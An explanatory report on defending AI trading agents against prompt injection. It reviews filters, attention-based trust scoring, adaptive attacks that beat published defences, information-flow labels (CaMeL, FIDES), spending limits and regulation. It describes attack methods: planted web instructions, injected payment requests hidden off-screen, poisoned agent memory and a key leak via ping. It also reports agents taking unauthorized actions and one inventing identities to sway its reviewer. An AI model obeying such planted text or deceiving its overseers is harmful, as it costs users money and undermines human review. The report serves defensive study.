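An injection filter is usually a small language model trained on ordinary text and known attacks. It checks each message before it reaches the agent and blocks any that resemble the attacks. Ann could put one filter between the web and her research agent and another between her two agents, without changing either agent.

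Unit 42 recommends another check, context grounding, which looks for instructions that are off topic or injected. Underhill says the aim is to keep instructions in line with what the user originally wanted. In Unit 42's second test, an order for 10 shares would stand out because the user had asked for news. But if Ann has told her financial agent to trade on contract news, a purchase of X is on topic, and the check is much less likely to flag it.

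An attacker can also present a request as part of the task. In Unit 42's test, the "processing requirements" were supposedly needed before the news could arrive. To catch this, the check has to determine from text the attacker wrote whether the extra step is necessary.

### Scoring trust from attention

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tries to use a model's internal state to judge the messages the model reads. As a language model reads, its attention heads assign weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text affects what comes next. The paper reports that messages with different faults produced different patterns of weights in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model.

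The researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, each of which was either sound or had one fault, being false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. For each fault, they trained a simple classifier on how strongly each attention head attended to the message. Their method, A-Trust, scores every message between agents for each fault and blocks the message if any score exceeds the threshold for that fault.

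In one test, a team of GPT-4o agents answered physics questions, and A-Trust cut the success rate of one attack on the team from 89.7% to 15.9%. The attacker intercepts messages between the agents and rewrites them so that the team refuses to do its task. This attack is quite unlike a plausible report about X.

Three other attacks tried to make the team answer wrongly, which is closer to Ann's case. For these, the researchers counted every wrong answer as a success for the attacker:

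| Attack | Wrong answers, no defence | Wrong answers, A-Trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| Agent's profile changed to introduce subtle errors | 54.7% | 39.2% |
| Errors inserted into an agent's messages | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Misinformation injected | 49.6% | 37.3% |

The team got nearly a third of the questions wrong without an attack, so the defence did better than these rates suggest. It removed between 71% and 85% of the errors that the attack added.

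A-Trust is weakest at checking facts, which is what matters most for catching a false finding. At the threshold the researchers derived, the factual classifier wrongly flagged 33% of sound messages, compared with at most 10% for the other faults. They therefore passed uncertain cases to a second model that could search Google. Searching works well for checking a physics claim, but a search for X's contract might find only the attacker's page.

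The researchers also removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. This caught every attacker in their tests, but it would miss a hostile research agent that sends one false report after 19 honest ones, because only 5% of its messages would be flagged.

He et al. discuss attackers who know about the defence but did not test any. They consider it unrealistic that an attacker could practise against the scores, because the scoring happens inside the system. However, anyone can download Llama-3.1-8B, and they shared their code and data, so an attacker could build a reasonable copy of the scoring.

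### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who practise. For most of these defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked each defence repeatedly, kept the attempts that came closest to working, and revised them. Computer programs did much of this work, and more than 500 people took part in a separate competition.

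The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of these defences were Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it, and Spotlighting, which sets off parts of the prompt with special markers. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The adaptive attacks often presented the malicious step as something the user's task required, which would probably also work against context grounding.

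Training the model itself did not help much either. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also got past filters, succeeding over 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful texts looked harmless out of context, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked many legitimate messages.

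These tests favoured the attacker. The attacking program received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, and the researchers chose not to tightly limit its computing power. Someone who controls only a web page would not see how close an attempt came to fooling Ann's filter. But if Ann used a public filter, they could practise on their own copy and then publish a page that fooled it.

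Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. That seems right for Ann, since fewer attacks would succeed with a filter. But a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks would not justify giving her financial agent freer use of the brokerage token.

By 2026 some security researchers had concluded that the main defence should lie outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, accepts that better models and filters can substantially reduce successful attacks. However, it conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. It also argues against relying on robust models alone, because natural-language requests are ambiguous and a model may misjudge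 what the user authorized even if nobody is attacking it.

The paper recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The model can request any action, but separate software, called a reference monitor, checks each request against a fixed policy before the action runs.

### No more trusted than the least trusted input

A reference monitor can only stop a report from causing a trade if it knows that the report influenced the request. Integrity labels supply this information. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the rule for data z that an agent derives from x and y:

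ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

Here ℓ is the label, and ⊔ (the "join") picks the less trusted of two labels. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the result is trusted only if both inputs are. Ann's request is trusted and the attacker's page is untrusted, so the research agent's report is untrusted. Anything the financial agent decides after reading the report is untrusted too.

The label depends on where data came from, not whether it is true, so even an accurate report based on the open web would be labeled untrusted. This makes the rule strict, but ordinary software keeps the labels, so an attacker can't change them with better wording.

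The rule has to cover everything the model read because nobody can yet reliably tell which input shaped an answer. One untrusted page therefore makes a whole report untrusted, even if the page contributed nothing to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, in which nearly everything ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. One possible remedy is to remove an input and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. If Ann's agent would buy Y with or without the report, the report probably didn't cause the purchase.

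Labels also need to last as long as the data. In the ElizaOS experiments, the agent stored an attacker's Discord message and later used it as ordinary history. If the stored message had kept an untrusted label, a monitor could have blocked the transfer that relied on that message. The paper analyses a similar failure in ChatGPT's macOS app, where a document or website could plant instructions in the app's stored memories that made the app send the user's later conversations to an attacker.

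### CaMeL

With labels alone, Ann's financial agent would lose the ability to trade as soon as it read a report. The Dual LLM pattern avoids this by using two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a second model that has no tools.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it would handle Ann's request for a briefing like this:

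1. The planning model reads only Ann's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program obtains the research, summarizes it and shows her the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the report, the interpreter gives the report to the second, quarantined model.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
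5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

A planted instruction can distort what the quarantined model writes, but it can't add a step to the program.

The tags are necessary because a fixed program can still use bad data. Suppose Ann asks for 10 shares of whichever company the report recommends. The program then includes a purchase, and the attacker only has to supply the ticker. The tag marks the ticker as coming from the web, so a policy can block its use in an order.

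### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it keeps untrusted text away from the planner.

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with that of the planner's context. It leaves trusted results visible. If a result would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that variable to another tool without reading its contents.

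If the planner needs information about a variable's contents, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer is stored in another variable. The planner can also read the variable directly, but its context then takes on the variable's label, and the policy blocks it from taking consequential actions, such as making a payment, from then on.

The policy can set different rules for different parts of a tool call. For example, it can let the agent email a summary of untrusted web pages only if the recipient's address came from a trusted source. For a share order, Ann might require the ticker and quantity to come from a trusted source but allow an untrusted note explaining the order.

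### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired the tasks with attacks that planted instructions in data the agent would read. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policies were off and none when they were on.

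That zero depends on how the researchers labeled the data and which attacks they counted. AgentDojo did not come with labels, so they marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks used. A real deployment would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use. AgentDojo's scoring also recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on, which the researchers excluded after checking them by hand. Across the systems they tested, the excluded cases included attempts that a policy had blocked, actions that a policy allowed, and attacks that altered the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions. An attack that puts a false finding in Ann's briefing would belong to the last group.

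The protection also prevented many legitimate tasks. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

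The plain average over the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with policies. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policies averaged only 42%, so hiding data in variables still helped.

Much of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. It sometimes confused their names or failed to use the quarantined model. When FIDES ran on o1, a stronger reasoning model, with the policies off, it completed only 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably fail even fewer tasks because of such mistakes.

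A better model can't complete the tasks that the policies are meant to block. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. Ann's standing instruction to buy on contract news has the same structure, because the news determines whether to trade and in which company.

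### A request for a briefing

These designs work well if Ann asks only for a briefing. CaMeL's program contains no purchase, so an instruction in the report to buy X never becomes an order. In FIDES, the planner normally receives the name of a variable instead of the report. If it opened the report and then proposed a purchase, the policy would block the purchase because the report had made the planner's context untrusted.

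Either design should have blocked the purchase in Unit 42's second test. The research assistant could still have sent its extra requirements, but they could not have authorized a trade because they came from an untrusted source. The drawback is some loss of flexibility. A research agent might need to ask which market Ann means, and a program written in advance can handle that question only if the planner allowed for it.

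The briefing can still repeat a false claim about X, but the financial agent has the label and could at least mark the claim as coming from the open web.

A read-only token would also prevent the purchase and is much simpler. The more elaborate designs are worth considering when Ann wants research to have only some influence on a trade.

### A choice between three stocks

Suppose Ann asks her financial agent to buy 10 shares of whichever of X, Y and Z the research agent recommends. The report has to affect this order, so a policy that required every part of the order to be trusted would make the request impossible.

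FIDES has a way to let a limited amount of untrusted information through. Its labels can record what type of answer the data contains as well as whether the data is trusted. A yes or no can carry less information than a choice from a list, which can carry less than free text. Ann's request could then proceed as follows:

1. The planner takes the three candidates and the quantity from Ann's request.
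2. FIDES stores the research report in a variable without showing it to the planner.
3. The quarantined model reads the report and has to answer "X", "Y" or "Z". Software that controls its output prevents any other answer.
4. FIDES labels the answer as untrusted, but also as a choice from a list of three.
5. The policy accepts such a choice as the ticker, and the financial agent places the order.

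The answer carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. An attacker who fully controls the report can therefore only choose among three orders. They can't raise the quantity, add a fourth company or request a transfer to their own account.

But an attacker who already owns X needs only one of those three orders. They publish a page about an invented contract, so the research agent ranks X first. The quarantined model correctly answers that the report favours X. Every label is accurate and the policy allows the order, so Ann buys X when research without that page might have led her to Y.

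Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate the quarantined model's answers, for example by placing an instruction in an email that makes it return an empty summary. The design limits how much information a restricted answer can carry, but the AgentDojo tests did not measure how well agents would use such answers. Costa and colleagues left them out because most of the tasks didn't need them.

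The number of bits also doesn't show how much money is at risk. A yes or no on selling everything Ann owns carries one bit, less than the choice between three small purchases, but a wrong answer could cost her far more. And if she made the same request on 20 trading days, each purchase would be limited to the three stocks, but the attacker could try to steer all 20 to X.

Ann could reduce the danger by adding "none of them" to the list, so that the quarantined model can decline when only one obscure site supports the leading candidate. With only the three names, the model has to pick one even if the evidence is poor. The fourth option raises the limit to two bits, and an attacker could use it to prevent a good purchase.

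The candidates also have to come from Ann or another trusted source. If the research agent proposes the three companies, an attacker may get X onto the list before the restricted choice begins. The design therefore doesn't work for requests such as Robinhood's sample prompt for little-known companies, where the customer wants the agent to find companies they don't know. The attacker would have many more companies to choose from, and fixed software could not tell a good discovery from a planted one.

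### The Rule of Two

A developer who doesn't want to track labels can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside world. An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent.

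Two of Meta's examples resemble Ann's agents. A research assistant reads the web and can send requests to any address, so the developer keeps private data away from it. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the customer's details, so it must ask before it makes a reservation or pays.

Ann's research agent can easily satisfy the rule. Her financial agent has two of the three properties because it can access her account and place orders. It also has the third, because the report it receives from the research agent may contain material from any website. A developer who trusts the research agent because Ann set it up herself might miss the third property and conclude that the financial agent needs no supervision. Splitting the work between agents satisfies the rule only if the developer also counts untrusted data that arrives through another agent.

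Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session, as long as an attack can't pass through all three. It is simpler to start a new session. After a briefing, Ann could open one with no research in it and order her shares there. She would lose this protection if the agent carried notes from the first session into the second.

The rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on detecting an attack. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, and that an agent that follows it can still fail if the user approves warnings without reading them. The rule would make Ann's agent ask before buying X, but it wouldn't help her decide whether the contract exists.

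### Gaps in the policy

Labels and policies protect only the data routes they cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines 11 real attacks on agents and traces each at least partly to data moving where it should not have. In one, a planted instruction made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read secret keys and leak them through the ping command. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly allowed ping to run without approval.

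The paper describes a similar gap on a larger scale in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had restricted its test agents' direct internet connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to make outside requests and communicate with one another. The restriction failed because the service had more access than the agents did and would act on their behalf.

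Ann's order tool could have the same weakness. If the financial agent can also use a browser where she is logged in to her broker, a policy on the order tool won't stop it from trading through the website. Ann would need to put a check on every route to her account, or limit the agent to one route.

Somebody also has to turn "Buy only what I asked for", which is clear to a person, into a policy that software can enforce, with a list of permitted tools, values and sources. A model could translate Ann's request into such a list, but the paper points out that current systems usually do this without validating the result. If the model mistranslated her request, the monitor would enforce the wrong policy.

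### Labels from another organization

FIDES tracks labels within one agent system, where the same software handles every message and tool result. This suits Ann if she runs both agents herself. If she hires a research agent from another company, she must rely on that company for the labels inside its system, and a hostile operator could mark an invented contract as trusted.

A signature on the label would not solve this, because it would prove only which company attached the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses that authentication establishes origin, not safety or correctness. Ann's system could safely believe an outside agent that labels its own report untrusted, but it should ignore a "trusted" label unless Ann has separately decided to rely on that company for that kind of information.

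More detailed labels would help with such decisions. The integrity label that Costa and colleagues describe can be a set of everyone who might have written the data. Combining two pieces of data combines their sets, so the label on a report based on X's official filing and an anonymous blog would list both X and the blogger. Ann could set a policy that rejects any report whose label includes an unknown writer. But A2A lets agents keep their tools and reasoning private, so an outside research agent could leave the blogger off the label, and Ann would have no direct way to find out.

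For now, the cautious choice is to treat everything from another organization's agent as untrusted, even when a signed card makes its identity certain.

### Adoption by late 2026

There is little public evidence that mainstream agent products tracked integrity labels by late 2026. Claude Code combined a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on the computer. The systems-security researchers recommend such controls outside the model, but permission rules alone do not record which web page influenced a request.

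OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions a user has authorized. It tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. Meta recommends using its rule alongside other protections, including Prompt Guard, one of the filters that adaptive attackers had beaten.

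Label tracking may have spread slowly because it blocks useful work and needs someone to label the data. Researchers also haven't solved how to pass labels accurately through a language model. Microsoft's researchers have published code and a tutorial for FIDES, so a developer could try it on an agent like Ann's. The developer would still have to decide which of her sources to trust and write a policy for each of her broker's tools.

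## Limits and approvals at the point of trade

Even if every filter and label fails and both of Ann's agents rate X an excellent purchase, the financial agent still has to send the order to her broker. The broker's software can reject the order under rules that don't depend on the report.

### Rules outside the agents

Brokers have to enforce limits and approvals on their own servers. A commentary in SC Media warns of order limits that are only "UI suggestions". An agent that calls the broker's tools bypasses the app's order form, so a limit that exists only in that form doesn't apply to it. At Robinhood, simulating an order and placing it are separate calls, so an agent can skip the simulation's warnings unless the broker makes placing the order depend on the simulation.

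Having another AI agent approve trades is a poor substitute for a fixed rule. *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, an entry in the risk framework of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes a compromised trading agent that feeds false market data to compliance agents so that they approve trades beyond the firm's limits. The entry gives no test results, but the compromised risk manager in Na and colleagues' simulation almost always did what the attacker wanted.

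The entry also warns about databases that several agents share. If Ann's financial agent could edit the file that holds its own limits, a poisoned report might lead it to raise them.

The table shows some rules that Ann or her broker could set.

| Control | Possible setting | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on order size | $500 | Cause many small orders |
| Cap on order rate | Four orders an hour | Continue until somebody notices |
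| Daily total | $1,000 | Start again the next day |
| Permitted stocks | Only those with over $10 million in daily trading | Influence the choice among those stocks |
| Permitted payees | Ann's own bank account | Cause bad trades, but no payments to strangers |
| Price check | At most 2% above the last closing price | Push the price up slowly beforehand |
| Delay | One hour for a stock Ann has never owned | Succeed if nobody looks within the hour |
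| Kill switch | Blocks new orders and cancels waiting ones | Keep the gains from completed trades |

Platforms differ in the limits they offer. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* compares five companies' terms. It reports that Coinbase lets customers cap the agent's capital and trade size and choose which assets it may trade. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account and describes no separate one. Robinhood confines the agent's trades to a dedicated account but lets it read all the customer's other accounts there, so a deceived agent can still see their contents.

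### How much an agent can spend

A cap on each order limits the damage only in combination with a limit on how many orders the agent can place. A rough formula is:

greatest exposure ≈ cap per order × orders per hour × hours to detection

If Ann's agent can place four $500 orders an hour, and she checks her account six hours after the first bad order, the attacker could have caused $500 × 4 × 6 = $12,000 of purchases.

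| Cap per order | Orders per hour | Time to detection | Greatest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 4 | 6 hours | $12,000 |
| $500 | 60 | 6 hours | $180,000 |
| $50 | 60 | 6 hours | $18,000 |
| $500 | 60 | 5 minutes | $2,500 |

An agent could realistically place sixty orders an hour. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested its agent before release, allowed automated tasks to run every minute and place more than one trade each time.

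The money in the account also limits how much the agent can buy. An agent with $5,000 in a cash account can't buy $180,000 of shares unless it repeatedly sells shares and reinvests the proceeds. If the account allows borrowing, Ann could lose more than she put in.

Faster detection helps as much as a lower cap. Robinhood sends a notification after every trade, but this speeds up detection only if the customer reads it. A broker could automatically pause an agent that starts trading far more often than usual. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent out millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody had attacked the firm, but its loss grew as it could in an attack, because orders went out faster than people could find the cause.

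A kill switch stops the exposure from growing once someone uses it. Under Robinhood's test terms, disabling the agent prevented new instructions but did not cancel orders the broker had already received. A safer switch would also cancel pending orders.

### Money spent and money lost

Exposure measures what the agent can spend, and Ann will usually lose less than that because she owns the shares afterwards. If she buys at price P and can later sell at price V, then

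loss = amount spent × (1 − V ÷ P)

If Ann's agent spends the full $12,000 on X at $2.20 a share and the price falls back to $2.00, she loses about $1,090. If the agent instead sends the $12,000 to the attacker's wallet, V is zero and she loses all of it. It therefore makes sense to set a much lower cap for payments than for purchases of widely traded shares.

When an agent trades back and forth, a limit on the size of Ann's holding would not catch the losses, but a daily limit on losses would. If the agent spends $500 on X at 5% above the usual price and sells at 5% below it, Ann loses about $48. Twenty such round trips would cost her about $950, although she never held more than $500 of X.

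### How the attacker makes money

The attacker profits by buying X before the agents do and selling to them at a higher price. The numbers here are invented, but they show why the company's size matters.

X normally costs $2 a share, and about $50,000 of its shares change hands each day. Over several weeks the attacker quietly buys 10,000 shares for $20,000, and then publishes the false story about a contract. If a thousand agents research the topic and each of the four steps succeeds half the time, about 60 agents will buy X. At $500 each, their orders come to $30,000, more than half of a normal day's trading, so the price rises. If the agents pay $2.20 a share on average and the attacker sells all 10,000 shares at that price, the attacker makes a profit of $2,000.

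When the price returns to $2, the 60 customers have lost about $2,730 between them, or $45 each. The attacker gets most of it, and other people who sold that day get the rest.

The same $30,000 would not help an attacker who held Apple shares. Billions of dollars of Apple shares change hands every day, so the agents' orders would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the trading. To move the price, the attacker would need far more agents or a story that the rest of the market also believed, like the false tweet in 2013.

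The agents also give the attacker someone to sell to. X trades so thinly that offering 10,000 shares on an ordinary day would push the price down and could wipe out the profit.

A profit of $2,000 is small for weeks of preparation, but the number of possible buyers is growing. Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents by early July, according to The Information, and more than twice as many by late September. If 1% of those 150,000 accounts each bought $500 of X, the orders would total $750,000, or 15 normal days of trading. But many customers use these accounts mainly for experiments or research, so 1% may be far too high.

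Ann's own cap holds her loss to about $45, but it does little to limit the attacker's profit, which depends on everyone's orders together. Only the broker can add them up. A broker that saw hundreds of agents suddenly buy the same obscure stock could pause those orders and look for the cause.

Ann could also refuse stocks in which her order would be a noticeable share of normal trading. Her $500 order is 1% of a day's trading in X, so a limit of 0.1% would block it but not purchases of Apple. The limit would also rule out many of the "little-known tickers" that Robinhood asks an agent to find in its sample prompt.

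The price check would also have helped, since a limit 2% above the previous close would have kept Ann from paying more than $2.04 a share. The broker has to get that closing price from the exchange, not from the agents, because false price data can mislead an agent as easily as false news.

### Trades, card payments and blockchain transfers

Most US share trades settle one business day later, when the shares and money officially change hands, but Ann can't use that day to back out. An exchange can cancel a trade made at an obviously wrong price, but a purchase at the current market price doesn't qualify just because she believed a false story, and the seller may be innocent.

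Still, Ann has some remedies after a share trade. She can sell X the same day, and the brokers' records show who sold. A regulator or court may then be able to recover the attacker's profit. If an agent pays a fraudster by card, the cardholder can dispute the charge.

Nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transfer without the recipient's cooperation. The thief returned most of the money that Bankrbot sent from Grok's wallet.

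In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on X a small tip in cryptocurrency. It sent everything it had, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account, and the transfer could not be undone. Finder says the safeguards on the big platforms would not have helped, because the bot was not a customer of any of them. A similar safeguard in the bot's own wallet, such as software that refused any transfer above $100, would have capped the loss at $100.

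A delay is therefore most useful for blockchain transfers, since the owner has to catch the mistake before the money goes out.

### Websites that ask agents for three dollars

An attacker who knows about spending limits can stay under them by asking for a small payment. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation website for a Python library. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that it would appear when an agent looked up the library, and hid text there telling the agent that it could fix an error by buying a developer licence for $3.00, or about 0.0012 ETH.

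The attacker placed this text off the edge of the screen, where a person would not see it but a program reading the page's code would. The same offer appeared in the structured data that websites provide for search engines, which an agent may treat as more reliable than ordinary text. The page also showed human visitors a request for payment, so the scam did not depend entirely on agents.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it with 26 language models in an environment with no real money. Four models paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B. Zscaler gives no success rate for repeated attempts, so a model that refused in this test might pay in another.

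It is less clear whether the site ever tricked a real agent. The wallet it named had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier scams. The OECD's entry on the campaigns can give the impression that agents had already paid, but Zscaler documented payments by agents only in its own test.

Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that he suspects the attackers chose amounts of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. Zscaler's test set no limits, so it doesn't show this, but the reasoning is plausible because a request for $3 would pass a cap like Coinbase's 5 USDC per research payment. Some of the related sites also sold market analyses, which a research agent might well want.

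A cap on each payment does little against repeated small payments. An agent that paid $3 every minute would spend $4,320 in a day. A daily limit would stop most of that, and a list of approved payees would stop even the first payment, since a stranger's website would not be on the list.

### Confirming the facts before the order

Limits reduce the cost of a bad trade but don't help the financial agent recognise one. If Ann lets it trade on contract news, the broker or some other program could hold each order until a source outside the agents' research confirms the contract.

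Some of Zscaler's results suggest that a reliable reference helps a lot. A second site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official address. When Zscaler also gave the models the real DeBank site, none of the 26 accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

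For X, the nearest equivalent would be an official company filing that a program fetches directly from the regulator's database. The research agent shouldn't supply the link, because the attacker could then choose a page that confirms the story. The program would find nothing for many real contracts, because US companies must report some major agreements within four business days but often don't have to report contracts won in the ordinary course of business. Ann would therefore miss some good trades.

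Delaying trades can serve a similar purpose. A ten-minute delay would have avoided the worst of the 2013 crash, because the Associated Press had denied the tweet by then. A false story about X could go uncorrected for days, so in that case a delay mainly gives Ann time to notice the order and cancel it. Delays also make trading on true news less profitable, because other investors can buy first.

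### What the approval screen should show

Ann could also approve each order herself. Unit 42 considers this the most effective defence against its own attack if the approval is out of band, meaning the request reaches her through a channel the agents can't write to. It proposes that the software running the agent pause before a sensitive action and ask the user for approval, either through a fixed part of the app that no language model writes or through a separate system such as a push notification.

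A separate approval channel isn't enough if the agent writes the approval request. Suppose the financial agent has just read a poisoned report and asks Ann to approve "today's routine rebalancing". She approves that description without seeing the order itself, and the broker buys X. The agent may have misdescribed the trade because the attacker told it to, or because it accepted the report as accurate.

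The broker's software should instead build the screen from the order that is waiting:

- Buy 240 shares of X
- Pay at most $2.04 a share, or $489.60 in total
- You have never owned this stock

The approval request should take the company's name from the broker's records, since a ticker alone is easy to misread. The approval should apply only to that exact order, so an agent that later changes the quantity has to ask again.

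Ann may want to know why the agent chose X, which isn't in the order. The app could show the agent's explanation separately, labeled as the agent's. The explanation would help her judge an honest proposal, but the attacker could also use it to persuade her, so the app should show the order first.

An agent may try to influence its reviewer even when no attacker is involved. SC Media describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it.

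When Robinhood launched agent trading in May 2026, it relied partly on the agent's own description of the order. Robinhood (2026) announced that agents would show customers a preview of their orders "when appropriate". It later made asking for approval the default, which is a clear improvement. Under the employee test terms, the agent presents each trade for review, but the terms don't specify whether the broker's software fills in the details.

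Other approvals cover less than a customer might expect. At the broker Public, customers approve each agent before it starts, but they don't necessarily see each trade.

### How well people review requests

There is little direct evidence on how carefully people check trades that an agent proposes, but a 2022 break-in at Uber is a reason for caution. The attacker had a contractor's password and repeatedly sent login requests to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, so the safeguard failed even though the requests were genuine and came through a separate channel.

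Legitimate requests can also make a reviewer less attentive. If Ann's agent proposes ten trades a day and one in a thousand is bad, she will on average approve good ones for about 100 days before a bad one appears. By then she may be tapping yes without reading. She would probably review better if the app asked her only about unusual requests, such as a first purchase of a stock or any payment to a new recipient, and applied fixed limits to the rest.

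Financial firms also rely heavily on people. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarizes a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Of 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures do not show how often human control catches a mistake.

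### What US regulators require

The US already requires some of these limits. The Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), dates from 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. They must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control, so it can't leave them to a customer's agent. If Ann's broker sends her orders through another firm, that firm may have to apply the checks instead.

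The rule would help if a deceived agent tried to buy a million shares of X, but an order for $489.60 would pass because the rule is meant to protect firms and markets from large errors, not to assess a customer's reasons for trading.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual report in December 2025. According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral and holds firms responsible for following them when they use AI. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on FINRA's website, Ruppert warns that agents may act beyond what a user intended or authorized, and says the agents firms are exploring include some that execute trades. The post creates no new requirements. In October 2026, Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, repeated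 that firms' supervisory duties "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew, *How FINRA is using AI*).

These statements mostly concern agents that firms use themselves, but Ann connects her own agent. Robinhood classes such agents as outside tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC in June 2026 to ask how it would oversee this arrangement. They asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and warned that many agents could make the same trade at once, which is what the attacker in Ann's case hopes for.

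The SEC has not filled the gap with a new rule. It proposed specific requirements for AI and similar technology in 2023 but withdrew them in June 2025 (Cahill Gordon & Reindel, *AI Compliance Considerations*, 2025). The head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", since guidance might come too late (Jarvis, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, 2026).

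### The UK and the EU

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

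The FCA holds firms and their senior managers responsible for the AI they use, even when another company supplies it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and that they can control the risks in real time. A broker could meet part of that expectation with order limits and a kill switch.

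EU rules in force since 2018 require investment firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and number of orders before sending them, and to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. It is less clear how far these rules cover an agent that a retail customer connects to a broker.

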